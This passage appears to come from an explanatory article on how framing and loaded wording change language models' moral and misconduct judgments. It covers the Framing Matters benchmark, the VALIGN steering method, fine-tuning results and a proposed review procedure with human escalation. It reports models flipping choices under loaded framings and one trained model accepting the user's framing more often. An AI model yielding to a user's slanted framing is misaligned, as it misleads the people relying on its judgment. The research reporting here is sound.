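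The method could still help models judge misconduct. A model could restate the complaint as the manager's lawyer might, list what both versions agree on and then revise its estimate. However, the two accounts would make different claims about what the manager intended, unlike the paired questions Lim and colleagues used. The model would have to weigh those claims instead of looking for an answer that fits both.

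### Changing the model

Developers can also try to make the model itself less sensitive to wording. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses framings closer to loaded wording. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" is reframed as either "unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Models choose between two options in each of the benchmark's 24,070 cases, which include moral dilemmas, medical emergencies and US Supreme Court cases.

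In a study by Hwang and colleagues, framings that appealed to particular values flipped 36% to 47% of the choices of three small open models, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. Ordinary wording would probably have less effect, because the researchers wrote each framing to favour the option the model had originally rejected. Some of the flips may also have been reasonable, since the framings can add or remove a claim of harm.

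Their remedy, VALIGN, leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes while it reads a prompt. A system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to rely on its core values. The method then adjusts h, the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer. It adds a direction w that the researchers extracted while the model described its own values:

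h* = h + αw.

Here α sets the strength of the push. The method next removes the directions v₁ to v₄ that changed most when the researchers varied how urgent or vivid a case sounded:

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ.

The table shows how often the value-laden framings flipped a choice.

| Model | Before | With VALIGN | Ordinary paraphrase, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% | 12.8% | 18.0% |
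| Mistral-7B | 36.3% | 31.5% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% | 32.5% | 21.5% |

After VALIGN, Llama's choices flipped less often under framing than they had under plain paraphrase before it, which suggests that the method made them more rigid in general. That could be harmful if the model became less responsive to new facts, and a flip rate doesn't measure that. VALIGN also needs access to a model's internal state, so a company that pays to use a model over the internet usually can't apply it.

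Hwang and colleagues compared VALIGN with simpler remedies. Telling the three models to be objective raised their overall flip rates from between 22% and 32% to between 51% and 53%. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the rates. Random choices between two options would produce a flip rate near 50%, so the instruction may have made these small models erratic instead of more sensitive to framing.

Fine-tuning has given mixed results. Jeong and Lee tested a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on artificial Chinese cases with innocent defendants to stop it from convicting too readily. It convicted 9% of the innocent defendants in cases like its training cases, 48% in another artificial collection and 83% in real Korean judgments. Jeong and Lee conclude that it had learned artificial signs of innocence. The difference between the Chinese and Korean legal systems probably also contributed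 to the failure.

Training a model to be consistent in one respect doesn't ensure that it resists loaded wording. *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained a model to argue about moral questions and reward its own arguments. The model's verdicts became more decisive and changed less when the order of the text changed. But it accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%, and a second judge model also found an increase.

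### A procedure for one misconduct report

The following procedure combines the more promising remedies and guards against their known failures, though nobody has tested it as a whole. Suppose a company receives this complaint: "The manager covered up the failed brake test. An engineer told me the manager wanted it kept out of the report. It's disgusting, and people could have died."

1. **Save the original.** Anyone who later reviews the case should be able to read it.
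2. **List each claim with its source.** The writer alleges that the manager left the test out deliberately. The writer bases this on what an engineer said, and doesn't claim to have heard the manager say it. The possible deaths go on the list because they affect how serious the matter is. "Disgusting" doesn't.
3. **Write three neutral versions from the list.** Each keeps the allegation of intent and attributes it to the writer, for example "The writer alleges that the manager omitted the test on purpose, and cites an engineer's account."
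4. **Check for changes in both directions.** A second model or a person looks for claims that the versions added and claims that they lost.
5. **Get the estimates in separate conversations.** The model judges the original and the three neutral versions, and every prompt ends with the same neutral question.
6. **Remove the engineer's account and ask again.** If the estimate doesn't fall, the model is probably not using the evidence, and its other answers deserve little trust.
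7. **Compare the results with the reporting threshold.** If the original and the neutral versions fall on different sides, a person decides.

Suppose the model's estimates are 82%, 85% and 86% for the neutral versions and 92% for the original. Averaging the neutral estimates in log-odds gives about 84%, so the original wording adds about 0.75 to the log-odds. With a threshold of 90%, only the original would trigger a report. The system should then send the case to a reviewer, who can ask the engineer exactly what the manager said.
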